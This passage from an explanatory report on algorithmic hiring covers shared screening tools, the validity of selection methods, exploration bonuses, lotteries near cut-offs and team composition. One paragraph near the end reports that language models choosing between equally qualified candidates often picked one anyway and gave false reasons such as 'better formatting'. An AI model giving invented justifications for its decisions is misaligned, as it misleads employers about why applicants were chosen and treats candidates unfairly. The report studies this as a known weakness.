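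A shared tool could avoid both problems by combining many separate judgements. In another of Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms that all used the average of everyone's scores hired the best people. Firms with separate scores did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary score did worst. But such a tool would be hard to build, because a vendor would have to collect the opinions of hiring managers at many companies, and those companies may have wanted a tool to avoid that work.

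Competition should provide some protection, because a firm that looks beyond the shared score can hire good people its rivals have overlooked. The additional candidates in Cowgill's experiment may be an example, since they were less likely to show evidence of a competing offer.

### When firms avoid one another's candidates

Firms that use the same applicant scores can still pursue different people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) models firms that can each interview only a limited number of people. An applicant's score in the model is their chance of passing an interview.

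Suppose 1,000 applicants are scored by their chance of passing an interview, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two firms can each interview 200 people, and anyone who would pass at one firm would also pass at the other. If both interview the top 200, whose average chance of passing is 90%, they hire 180 people between them. If they divide the top 400, whose average chance is 80%, they hire 320.

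Each firm also benefits from dividing the applicants. When both firms interview the same person, each has at most a 50% chance of hiring them, because a person with two offers picks one at random. If only one firm interviews an applicant who scores 0.6, it has a 60% chance of hiring them. The gain from avoiding competition grows when there are more firms and each interviews fewer people.

To do this, a firm needs to know which candidates its rivals are interviewing. Baek and colleagues show that a firm could need hundreds of observations to learn this from its own hiring records. They conclude that the platform would have to tell firms how much competition there is for each candidate.

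This would help people just below the top of the ranking. In the example, those ranked 201st to 400th gain interviews but nobody below them does, so better coordination between the firms would not help an unusual candidate whom the tool ranks 700th. The model also has only one round of interviews, whereas a real firm with an unfilled job would probably return to the list. The number of people hired may therefore vary less than in the model, which would bring the result closer to Hedden and Raghavan's assumption of a fixed number of jobs.

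### The same decisions and the same people

The pymetrics data are good evidence that one vendor's models reject the same people more often than expected by chance. It is less clear whether other vendors' tools do the same, because few of them are likely to reuse one set of game results across employers. Résumé tools from different vendors could still reject the same people if they run on language models with similar biases, such as favoring machine-written text.

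Employers that reject the same people don't necessarily hire people who are more alike. In a simulated market with 1,000 applicants and 500 jobs, Peng and Garg found that firms with separate evaluations hired almost only the most valuable applicants. Firms with a shared score hired a mixture of strong and weak applicants, because no other evaluation corrected the score's mistakes. The shared score therefore produced the more varied group, although few employers would want variety that comes from hiring weaker applicants.

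By contrast, if a shared tool consistently marks down people with career breaks, they go to the bottom of every firm's list, and fewer of them find jobs anywhere. Even then, each firm's staff might not become more uniform. With separate tools, a firm that likes bold people and a firm that likes cautious people could each have a uniform staff. If they switched to a shared tool that ignored boldness, each might hire a mixture of bold and cautious people.

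Bommasani and colleagues' data include the models' recommendations but not the employers' final choices, so the data can't show which of these happened. The models recommended roughly 1,400 applicants for the average position, so the similarity of the people hired would have depended heavily on how employers chose among them.

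## Which undervalued traits matter and whether they can be measured

Some traits that screening tools miss would not benefit an employer. A trait is undervalued only if people who have it do better work or improve their colleagues' work, if current screening gives it little weight, and if an employer can assess it without too much time or expense. A love of opera fails the first condition for most jobs, and a relevant degree fails the second. Kindness may well meet the first two but fail the third, because anyone can claim to be kind in a cover letter.

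Psychologists have tried to measure many of the traits that critics often assume can't be measured, such as kindness, curiosity and judgement. Their measures range from quite good to nearly useless. Even the good ones can't help applicants whom a résumé filter rejects before they are tested.

### What a correlation of 0.4 is worth

The best selection methods have a validity, or correlation with later performance, of about 0.4. Looking at who gets hired gives a fairer picture of their usefulness than the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for, which is only 16% (0.4 squared). Suppose a firm hires the top 50 of 1,000 applicants by score, and both scores and performance follow bell curves.

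| Validity | Share of applicants the average hire outperforms | Hires who do worse than the average applicant | Hires who are among the 50 best applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 50% | 25 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.2 | 66% | 17 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 9 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 89% | 3 | 15 |

At 0.4, the firm does far better than a lottery, but it still turns away 41 of the 50 best applicants. If it had only two applicants, the one with the higher score would be the better worker about 63% of the time.

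### How well each method predicts performance

The main recent estimates come from *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which re-examined decades of meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of many earlier studies. A follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compares the new figures with those Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. The last column of the table gives the validity a method would exceed in about 90% of settings.

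| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Situational judgement test | None | 0.26 | 0.13 |
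| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Openness questionnaire | None | 0.06 | −0.03 |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. A work sample is a piece of the job itself, such as fixing a bug. The methods at the top of the table mostly test what a particular job requires, while those that measure general traits tend to do worse.

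Years of experience, which knockout questions and résumé filters routinely use, ranks near the bottom of the table, as do unstructured interviews. *Hiring Algorithms and Choice* describes a study of 24 people whom Yale's medical school accepted after an interview but who studied elsewhere. They did statistically no better than 27 students at the same schools whom Yale had interviewed and rejected. The groups were small, but the result is consistent with the low ranking of unstructured interviews.

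Results vary widely around these averages. Sackett and colleagues suggest thinking of structured interviews as "0.42, plus or minus 0.24". A cautious employer might prefer the biographical questionnaire, which has a slightly lower average but a better low end. Structured interviews with a human are also too expensive for any firm to give to 1,000 people, and a job knowledge test is little use for a job that people learn after they start.

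### The dispute over the corrections

Most of the fall since 1998 comes from a change in one statistical correction. Researchers often test a firm's current staff, and if the firm hired those people partly for high scores, the scores will be bunched together. The correlation with performance then looks weaker than it would among applicants. To undo this, researchers need the ratio *u*, the spread of scores among workers divided by the spread among applicants. The simplest formula turns the observed correlation *r* into

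$$r_c=\frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1+r^2\,(1/u^2-1)}}.$$

A correlation of 0.31 becomes 0.44 if *u* is 0.67, but only 0.35 if *u* is 0.86.

Sackett and colleagues point out that about 80% of the studies behind the older estimates tested current staff, who had almost never been hired on the basis of the test in question. Their scores should therefore be nearly as spread out as applicants' scores. Earlier researchers had nevertheless corrected these studies using values of *u* from the other studies, in which firms had chosen applicants partly by the test. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound basis for one.

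Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reject this as guesswork. They say researchers should look at how narrow the range of scores actually was, and that dismissals, promotions and resignations narrow the range, as hiring does. The cognitive ability estimate rests mainly on a US government aptitude test whose manual reports the spread of scores for every sample. John Hunter's 1983 analysis of those data produced the value of 0.67.

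Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) respond in *A reply to commentaries* with a newer set of studies of the same test, covering about 38,000 people. In those studies, the estimated spread of scores was only 6% larger among applicants than among workers, compared with 50% in Hunter's older set. They also derive a *u* of 0.86 from another team's reanalysis of the older reports. A meta-analysis of studies done since 2000 found an even lower validity for cognitive tests, 0.23. Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that it over-represents studies designed to promote rival tests, but Sackett and colleagues found no sign of that in a preliminary check.

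The newer data seem to favour a small correction, at least for cognitive tests. The size of the correction matters less for undervalued traits than the debate suggests, because no plausible correction would bring the estimated validity of years of experience close to that of a structured interview.

A separate problem is that most of these studies judge performance by supervisors' ratings. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, argue that only about a quarter of the variation in ratings reflects the person rated. They would multiply the squared correlation by four, so that an observed correlation of 0.3 accounts for 36% of the variation that matters instead of 9%. A reply, *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, defends the usual measure. Neither approach helps with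 a trait that supervisors fail to notice or dislike. Sackett and colleagues accept that ratings may leave out part of good work, which is called criterion deficiency.

### Teamwork and social skill

Economists have tested for good team players, defined as people who make a group do better than its members' individual skills would predict. A résumé can list team projects, but it can't show whether the applicant helped or hurt the team's results.

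Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, found a way to tell. Participants first worked alone on tests of memory, pattern recognition and finding the maximum of an unknown function. Then the researchers randomly put them into groups of three to do similar tasks together, and reshuffled the groups so that each person worked in up to four. They predicted each group's result from its members' solo scores. A person's team player index is the average amount by which their groups beat the prediction:

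$$\hat\beta_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{g\,\ni\, i}\left(G_g-\hat G_g\right),$$

where $G_g$ is a group's result, $\hat G_g$ is the prediction and $n_i$ is the number of groups person *i* joined. Someone whose four groups finished 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 standard deviations above the prediction and 0.2 below it would have an index of 0.2. One good result could be due to the other two members, but they change each time.

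The final sample was 255 people in 343 groups. A person one standard deviation higher in the underlying ability raised a group's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% as much as skill at the task itself. The index had no significant relation to IQ, education, gender or the three personality traits in the study, including agreeableness. It correlated at 0.16 with scores on a test in which people identify emotions from photographs of eyes.

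These results separate traits that raise a person's own output from traits that matter only in groups. IQ correlated at 0.37 with a person's total effect on their groups, but at only 0.05 with the team player index. People with high IQs helped mostly by being good at their share of the task. Skill at reading emotions was linked to a further gain that solo tests of task skill would not have predicted. Weidmann and Deming also found that team players' groups were more likely to keep working until time ran out, a hint that team players get others to try harder.

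One weak spot in the evidence is the check on the index, in which the researchers gave 85 of the groups a new code-breaking task. Groups with a higher average index did better, but chance would produce a link that strong about 18% of the time. Groups with at least one outstanding team player did significantly better, although that was one of several comparisons.

The experiment is impractical as a hiring method because four groups are too few to score one person reliably, and each participant cost $100 in payments alone. The test using photographs of eyes is cheap and hard to fake, since the answers are right or wrong, but with a correlation of 0.16 it would identify few of the real team players. An employer using it might also reject the autistic engineer from the earlier example, who could work well with colleagues despite being bad at reading strangers' eyes.

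### A leadership test with artificial teammates

An employer could make such a test affordable by replacing the other people with software. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) recruited 249 people, who each led six groups of three humans and six groups of three AI agents running on GPT-4o. About half led the humans first. Each group solved puzzles, such as finding the fault in a machine, using clues split among its members. Followers could talk only to the leader, by text, and the leader then divided 100 points among five possible answers.

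Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below solved 10%. The weaker leaders' answers were close to uninformed guesses, as if they had learned little from their teams.

Leaders' scores with AI followers correlated at 0.67 with their scores with human followers, or 0.81 after adjusting for random error in both tests. Part of that correlation comes from skills such as fast typing and puzzle-solving, which help a leader with any followers. After the researchers removed the effects of such skills, the correlation was 0.52, or 0.69 with the adjustment. An employer would have only scores that include random error, but even a correlation of 0.52 suggests that the AI version measures much of the same skill as the human version. The AI version cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human version, and didn't require getting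 four people online at once.

In both versions of the test, good leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their followers and said "we" more often. The number of words made no difference. Warm, positive language was associated with success when the followers were human, but not reliably when they were AI agents. Warmth therefore counts for less in the AI version than it did with human followers, which weakens the case for using that version to keep warm people from being screened out mechanically.

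Applicants can't bluff, because the score depends on their answers to the puzzles. They could learn a routine, such as asking each follower for every clue, but the employer wouldn't mind if they kept doing it at work. If the employer scored the conversation instead, applicants would soon fill it with questions and the word "we", just as they now fill résumés with keywords.

*Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2023) used chat messages to estimate how well people understood what their teammates knew. In 29 human teams, estimates from the first quarter of the messages explained about 8% of the variation in final performance. Unlike job applicants, these people had no reason to write for the scoring system, so the same risk applies to using this measure in hiring.

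Weidmann and colleagues have yet to link their test to success in real leadership jobs, which they call a crucial next step. The test's AI followers were obliging and showed none of the grudges, office politics or deliberate withholding of information that a manager has to deal with.

### Working well with AI

Using AI well may be a separate skill from solving problems alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed how 667 people did on reasoning problems with and without an AI assistant. They estimated each person's ability to work alone and ability to work with AI separately, using item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of problems together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

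Riedl and Weidmann report that the ability to work well with AI is distinct from the ability to work well alone. People who were better at inferring what others know did better with AI, but no better alone. Help from GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and help from a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised it by 23. People with less ability gained the most, although the most able still did best overall.

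They call these gains synergy, but *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, reserves the word for pairs that beat both the person alone and the AI alone. On average, the pairs did not. Beating only the person is easier, because anyone working with an AI better than they are can do it by copying the AI's answers. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) similarly argues that comparing people with and without AI doesn't show whether the AI's contribution adds to theirs, replaces it or combines with it into something neither had.

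Current models are also far more capable than the two in the study and may need less careful explanation from their users. And people may be able to learn the skill. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn to work with AI. If a few weeks' practice is enough, an employer would do better to train people than to reject those without practice.

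Measures of the ability to work with AI are at an early stage. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) divides leadership in AI-assisted work into behaviours such as being candid about how one uses AI and changing course when the evidence changes. Work to justify using its questions in research is still under way, and using them to hire would require further evidence. The ability to work with AI may be an undervalued trait, but nobody has yet shown that a hiring test for it works.

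### Originality, curiosity and speed of learning

Originality means producing ideas that are new and useful, and curiosity means wanting to find things out without being told to. The closest measure in the validity table is the personality trait of openness to experience, which has a validity of only 0.06. Asking about behaviour at work instead of in general doubles that to 0.12. At that level, the higher scorer of two applicants would be the better worker about 54% of the time.

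Original people may still be useful, since the studies measured overall performance and most jobs offer few chances to be original. An idea that saves a company millions may also come only once in ten years, or improve another department's results more than the rating of the person who had it. But the studies show that an openness questionnaire is a bad way to find such people for an ordinary job. The questionnaire is also easy to fake, since anyone can claim to love new ideas, although applicants may play down their creativity if they expect an AI to judge them.

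A work sample with an open-ended problem looks more promising. A marketing firm could ask candidates to plan a campaign on a tiny budget and have experienced staff judge the results without seeing the candidates' names. The overall validity of 0.33 for work samples is based on ratings of general job performance, so this version might not identify originality. Judges may also favor ideas like their own.

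Speed of learning is easier to measure. Cognitive ability tests predict how well people learn in training, and Sackett and colleagues consider them the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training. Applicants can practise for these tests, but they can't score well just by claiming to learn quickly. The self-taught programmer without a degree might do very well on one.

A serious drawback of these tests is that Black test-takers score lower on average than White ones, by 0.79 standard deviations in the data that Sackett and colleagues compiled. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off that passed half of White applicants would pass only about 21% of Black applicants, far below the 40% needed to meet the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact. For structured interviews, the gap is 0.23 standard deviations, and the corresponding pass rate would be about 41%, just above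 the threshold.

The revised estimates reduce the conflict employers face between accurate prediction and fair selection rates. Sackett and colleagues calculate that a combination of six methods has a validity of 0.61 with a cognitive test and 0.56 without one. Under the old estimates, dropping the test would have cut validity from 0.66 to 0.46.

### Practical judgement

Practical judgement is the ability to make sensible decisions with limited time, information and resources. In *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024), Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues found that economic decision-making skill and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) predicted how well people managed, while age, gender and ethnicity did not.

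Researchers can measure decision-making skill with the Assignment Game, in which the player is a manager who assigns workers to tasks. If Ana is slightly faster than Ben at packing and three times as fast at repairs, she should do the repairs and Ben should pack, even though she is better at both. Many people miss this when there are more workers and the numbers are harder to compare. Scores on the game were among the best predictors of how well people led both humans and AI agents in the leadership experiment.

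A game in which applicants allocate imaginary workers tests a skill that meets the conditions for an undervalued trait better than most. Résumés barely reflect the skill, the test is cheap, and an applicant who doesn't understand the problem can't fake the solution. The main doubt is how well the results apply to the rest of a job, such as dealing with angry customers. A good strategy might also spread online within a month, and applicants could then copy it.

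Situational judgement tests cover more of everyday work. They describe a problem, such as a colleague who keeps missing deadlines, and ask what the best response is or what the applicant would do. Their validity is 0.26 in both forms. Asking what applicants would do encourages flattering answers, while asking for the best response measures whether they know it, not whether they have the courage to act on it. In the six-method combination, the situational test had a slightly negative weight, so it probably adds little for an employer that already uses the others.

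### Integrity and willingness to dissent

Integrity tests are meant to predict whether people will be honest and reliable at work. They do well on average, with a validity of 0.31, and have the second-largest weight in the six-method combination, after structured interviews. But their validity varies widely, with a low end of 0.05. Dishonest candidates also have a strong incentive to lie on tests that ask about their own attitudes and past conduct.

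None of the methods in the validity table is meant to measure willingness to dissent, though an engineer who tells her boss that a product is unsafe may save lives and the company. A reliability test could even lower her score if it treats a history of conflict with managers as a bad sign.

Supervisors' ratings are a particularly poor criterion for validating tests of useful dissent. If half of managers valued useful dissenters and half resented them equally strongly, even a test that identified them perfectly would have zero validity when measured against those ratings, and a vendor checking its data would discard it.

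Interviewers often ask about a time when the candidate disagreed with a manager, but this mostly identifies people with a good story ready. A work sample with a planted problem would be harder to rehearse. An accountant, for example, might be told to approve a set of figures by noon when one invoice is plainly false. This would at least show behaviour. Once applicants heard about the test, though, they would look for the false invoice and object to it, knowing that no boss would be annoyed. Dissent probably matters a good deal in some jobs, but the risk that makes it valuable is almost impossible to reproduce in a selection test.

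### Unusual experience

Years of experience, which have a validity of 0.07, measure how long somebody worked but not what they did in that time. A biographical questionnaire covers this more directly. The best kind, with a validity of 0.38, gives points for answers that were associated with good performance among earlier workers, so it can reward experiences that no recruiter would have thought of.

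But like any model trained on past staff, it can only learn from experiences that enough earlier workers had. It would probably give the returning database administrator no points for her years as a carer. People with the most unusual backgrounds may therefore get the least help from this method, even though it has the best record of assessing background.

Job knowledge tests and work samples avoid the problem because nobody has to decide what six years of caring is worth. The test will show whether her database skills have gone stale, and it may also show any unusual skill at untangling other people's records that she gained from arguing with hospitals. These tests are harder to fake than a résumé, provided the employer confirms who is taking them.

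Unusual experience is more a mix of traits than a single one, and its value depends on the job, so looking for a single correlation with performance would make no sense. If a firm gave points for any unusual career, applicants would soon learn to describe ordinary careers as unusual.

### Personality scores from software

Some vendors offer to infer personality from a video, a game or a piece of writing instead of a test. Even a good inference would predict job performance only weakly. Suppose an AI score correlates at 0.5 with a conscientiousness questionnaire, which itself correlates at 0.21 with performance. If the score predicts performance only through conscientiousness, its correlation with performance would be 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.1. The higher scorer of two applicants would be the better worker 53% of the time.

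The inference may be much worse than that. A score that changes with the lighting, as in the Cambridge researchers' demonstration, partly reflects the lighting rather than the candidate, and recruiters may not notice because the number looks precise.

Ones and Viswesvaran, who disagree with Sackett and colleagues on many other points, warn that underrating established tests could push employers towards alternatives with less evidence. They say that evidence for games is sparse and that judging character from faces has no empirical support. Sackett and colleagues left games and automated video interviews out of their comparison and hoped that enough validity studies would soon appear. An employer considering one of these tools could at least submit the same applicant twice, in different rooms and file formats, to see whether the score changes before checking whether it predicts anything.

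### The value of choosing one's colleagues

Judging traits by whether they improve work assumes that better work is the only reason to prefer one colleague to another. Bhargava and Assadi dispute this in *Hiring Algorithms and Choice*. They begin with the puzzle of why firms still interview candidates. People are bad at predicting performance from interviews, and algorithms are often better at predicting it, so if interviews exist to predict performance, firms that keep holding them are wasting money out of overconfidence.

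Bhargava and Assadi draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argued that having a choice can be valuable for reasons other than the quality of the result. Most people would not want even an excellent algorithm to pick their friends. Colleagues aren't friends, but people spend much of their lives with them, and Bhargava and Assadi think that being able to choose whom we relate to at work is an important source of value.

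On this view, a team may reasonably prefer the funnier of two equally good engineers, even though humour does not meet the test for an undervalued trait. The argument also does not depend on interviewers being able to detect anything, which would be hard to show given the evidence on unstructured interviews.

Letting employees choose whom they work with benefits them, but the person they turn down loses an income. Rivera's evaluators were making this kind of choice when they hired people who shared their hobbies. And in many large firms, the interviewer will never work with the new employee, so they are hardly choosing a working relationship.

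Bhargava and Assadi claim only that algorithms shouldn't replace interviews entirely. A firm could respect that by letting the new hire's future teammates choose among five candidates who all did well on a work sample. Their argument gives much less support for letting a recruiter reject a stranger who seems a poor fit after half a minute with a résumé.

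## How selection rules and audits could make room for unusual candidates

Most screening tools put forward the applicants with the highest scores, regardless of how certain each score is. An applicant of a familiar type who scores only slightly higher therefore goes ahead of one the firm knows little about. Other rules would give the unfamiliar applicant a better chance, though each has a drawback for the employer.

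### How an exploration bonus works

An exploration bonus is extra points for candidates whose performance is uncertain, so that the employer learns about unfamiliar types. The idea comes from the mathematics of slot machines, where a player must divide a limited number of turns between the machine that has paid best so far and machines they have hardly tried. In hiring, it has five steps:

1. Predict each applicant's chance of success from past results.
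2. Estimate how uncertain the prediction is, which depends largely on how many similar people the firm has already tried.
3. Add a bonus that grows with the uncertainty.
4. Hire or interview the applicant with the highest total.
5. Record how that person does, then recalculate the predictions and bonuses.

Suppose a firm adds a bonus to each applicant's predicted chance of success, equal to 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of similar people it has already hired. Applicant A resembles 400 earlier hires, so A's bonus is 0.4 / 20 = 0.02. Applicant B resembles only 16, so B's is 0.4 / 4 = 0.10. The model predicts a 0.60 chance of success for A and 0.55 for B. The totals are 0.62 and 0.65, so the firm chooses B, despite A's higher predicted chance of success.

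If the firm tries 48 more people like B and 65% of them succeed, the prediction for that type rises to 0.625, and people like B beat A without any bonus. If they succeed only as often as the model predicted, the bonus shrinks until, after 17 people, A's type is ahead again. Each of those 17 choices lowers the expected number of successful hires by 0.05. In total, the firm gives up 0.85 expected successes, less than one good hire, to check whether it was underrating a whole type of applicant.

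Some unusual candidates would still be rejected even with the bonus. In the earlier example, a firm's three hires with career breaks all left within months. If its model now predicts 0.20 for such people, a bonus of 0.4 / √3, or 0.23, raises their score only to 0.43. A larger bonus would give them another chance, but would also bring in more weak candidates of every rare type. The bonus also applies only to unusual traits that appear in the model's data, so an exceptionally patient person with an ordinary résumé gets nothing extra.

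### What an exploring model would have done at one firm

Li and colleagues applied this method to past applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at their Fortune 500 firm. They trained two models on 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017, then worked out whom each would have selected for interview from 39,947 later ones. The standard model selects the people with the best predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model starts with the same predictions and adds a bonus proportional to

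$$B(X)=\sqrt{(X-\bar X)'\,V^{-1}(X-\bar X)}.$$

Here *X* is the list of an applicant's recorded details, X̄ is the average list, and *V* adds up how much the people in the training data varied on those details. An applicant gets a large bonus for being far from average in ways the firm has rarely seen. The researchers multiplied the bonus by 1.96 to make the total an optimistic estimate, near the top of the plausible range.

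These results are from the version Li and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026. Each method selected the same number of people.

| Who selects | Share of those selected whom the firm would hire | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. They made up a far smaller share of the standard model's picks and a far larger share of the exploring model's. Both models would have nearly tripled the recruiters' success rate. The gap between the models' success rates, 32% and 27%, is less certain because the estimates are noisy, and by the end of the 16 months the two models' picks looked equally good.

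The models' hiring rates are partly estimates, but a comparison limited to applicants who were interviewed also favors the exploring model. In this comparison, the exploring model and a model that imitates the recruiters each picked half of the applicants. The firm had hired 17% of those picked only by the exploring model and 6% of those picked only by the imitating model.

Some people got an interview only because the firm happened to assign them to a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline candidates, the firm hired about 8.5% of those with high exploring scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. This difference is much smaller than the one in the table, but it may be a better guide for an employer that uses the model only to decide between borderline candidates.

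Nobody has run the exploring model live at this firm. In the reconstruction, it could learn only from candidates it selected whom recruiters had also interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it got only five results. Its uncertainty about theatre graduates stayed high, so it probably kept exploring them longer than a live version would. If the recruiters had picked the five best, the model would also have overestimated the other 45, although the researchers found no sign that recruiters could spot hidden quality.

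Neither model visibly learned anything in 16 months of real data, so Li and colleagues simulated a rise in one group's chance of being hired during 2018, until the firm would have hired every member. When that group was Black applicants, the exploring model detected the rise much sooner than the standard one. Because the simulated change was enormous, the result shows that the mechanism works but gives little indication of how fast it would detect a modest mistake. In simulations where a group's quality fell, the exploring model selected far fewer of its members, which a quota would not do.

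The study measured diversity by race and gender, so it is only indirect evidence about people with unconventional careers. The most relevant result comes from a version of the exploring model that had no data on race, ethnicity or gender. Removing these data lowered the Black and Hispanic share of its picks from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and raised the Asian share from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants were the largest group, so including ethnicity had made them look more typical. Without it, their less common education and work histories earned them larger bonuses. The estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. An American employer would probably prefer this version, because scoring applicants differently by race is legally risky.

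However, every job in the data required a bachelor's degree, so the self-taught programmer would have gained nothing. A model can explore only among people who pass the knockout questions.

An employer can also explore more cheaply by interviewing applicants than by hiring them. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) treats hiring as a series of stages, from résumé screening to phone interviews to visits, that become more informative and more expensive. Its algorithms decide which applicant to interview next. In simulations using data from a large American graduate programme in computer science, the algorithms either chose better groups than the existing process or spent less. A twenty-minute call with applicant B would resolve some of the uncertainty before the firm commits to a salary. Even so, a firm has to pay for exploration before it benefits, and Hedden and Raghavan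 doubt that users of a shared tool would accept that.

### Drawing lots near the cut-off

Applicants just above and just below a cut-off sometimes have scores too close to justify treating them differently. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose giving some places to the highest scorers and filling the rest by lottery.

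In the earlier vacancy, 600 applicants remained and the recruiter had time to read 90 applications. Under one version of the proposal, the recruiter would read the top 45 and another 45 drawn at random from the 90 people ranked 46th to 135th, with slightly better odds for applicants with higher scores. The person ranked 130th, whose application the recruiter would otherwise not read, would have a nearly even chance of being read.

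Selecting partly by lot can reduce accuracy only slightly. Jain and colleagues tried it on Swiss records of unemployed people, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time. Filling half the places by lot among people near the cut-off reduced accuracy by 0.8%, because those just above and just below it hardly differed. These data are not about hiring, and an employer whose scores predict well would lose more accuracy.

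Lotteries also help when many employers use similar tools. In one of the paper's simulations, a lottery lowered each decision-maker's expected benefit by about 2% and reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%. Each decision-maker runs its own lottery, so an applicant rejected by one may be selected by another.

Jain and colleagues also defend lotteries as fair. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that if two people with equal claims to something scarce should have equal chances of getting it, it is implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a lottery could then give a scarce medicine to someone with almost no claim to it. Limiting the draw to people near the cut-off largely avoids that problem.

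But it also limits the help for unusual candidates, since the person ranked 240th is still excluded. In a version that suits them better, the employer trains the model several times, each time on a different half of its data. Anyone whom all the copies rank at the top gets a place, and the others get a chance in proportion to how many copies rank them there. If three of eleven copies rank a former nurse among the best programmers, she enters the draw with a weight of 3/11, whatever her average rank. On the Swiss data, one type of model lost 0.2% this way, compared with 0.6% when the same share of places went to people near the cut-off.

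A third version works against the people it seems designed to help. It flags applicants who are unlike anyone in the data, takes away the places that some of them had won on their scores, and reassigns those places by lottery among everyone flagged. In one test, 20% of the people competed for about 1% of the places. At those rates, about 120 of the 600 applicants would compete for a single place, and an unusual applicant who had scored well could lose the place they had won.

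*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) points out another weakness of lotteries. They create a new sharp cutoff at the lower edge, so the person ranked 135th has nearly an even chance of selection and the person ranked 136th has none. The paper offers a rule under which a small change in score can cause only a small change in the chance of selection.

An employer could use an LLM to identify tied candidates by letting it decline to choose, but many models do this poorly. Castleman and colleagues gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates with different demographic signals. Most models picked one of the two more than 10% of the time, sometimes citing "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. Choosing at random would have been more honest than giving a false reason.

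### Choosing people for what they add to a team

Under all of these rules, a firm still judges applicants one at a time. A firm that is hiring several people could instead consider which combination would work best together.

Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, study tasks where a team's result depends on its best individual contribution, such as finding one good idea for a product. Suppose steady candidates always produce an idea worth 6 points, while erratic candidates produce one worth 10 points 40% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4. An employer who chose a team of three by average performance would pick only steady candidates.

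| Team of three | Expected value of its best idea |
|---|---|
| Three steady | 6.00 |
| Two steady, one erratic | 7.60 |
| One steady, two erratic | 8.56 |
| Three erratic | 7.84 |

The mixed team does best, and the team of top individual scorers does worst. The mixed team's two erratic members have a 64% chance of producing at least one brilliant idea between them, and its steady member provides a decent one when they fail.

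Kleinberg and Raghu prove that tests of individual performance are ineffective for this kind of task, whereas tests of "potential" can select a team whose result is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible. One way to measure potential is to score people by the best of several attempts. Here an erratic candidate would score 7.84 and a steady one 6, so the firm would hire three erratic people, who would do about 92% as well as the ideal team. Kleinberg and Raghu also show that for some other team tasks, no test of individuals can reliably select a nearly optimal team.

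The argument depends heavily on the kind of work. If three people each handle one stage of a payroll and a single failure ruins it, the team is only as good as its worst contribution. Three steady people would still be worth 6 points, while three erratic ones would average 0.64. Choosing candidates for how well they combine also requires seeing each one attempt something several times. And it makes rejections harder to explain, since the firm may reject a good applicant only because it has already chosen two similar people.

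### Replacing requirements with short trials

An employer could drop knockout questions about degrees or years of experience and ask applicants to do a small piece of the job. Work samples predict performance considerably better than years of experience, and they suit people whose histories are hard to interpret.

Trials take much more time than yes/no questions. If 600 applicants each do a two-hour trial and staff take 15 minutes to mark each one, applicants spend 1,200 hours and staff spend 150. Paying the applicants $30 an hour would cost $36,000. Giving the trial to only 60 people would reduce marking to 15 hours and pay to $3,600, but the firm would need another way to choose the 60. An exploration bonus or a lottery would be sensible at this stage, because choosing the wrong person for a trial costs the firm about two hours' pay, much less than a bad hire.

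Unpaid trials also favour people with free evenings, which current carers seldom have. Applicants may use a chatbot for a take-home task, so the employer would need to supervise the task or ask afterwards how they did it. A firm that shortens the trial to save money will learn less about the applicant.

### What an audit for sameness would measure

None of this tells an employer whether its present tool has a problem. An audit for sameness could start with the spread of backgrounds before and after screening. One simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen people have different backgrounds:

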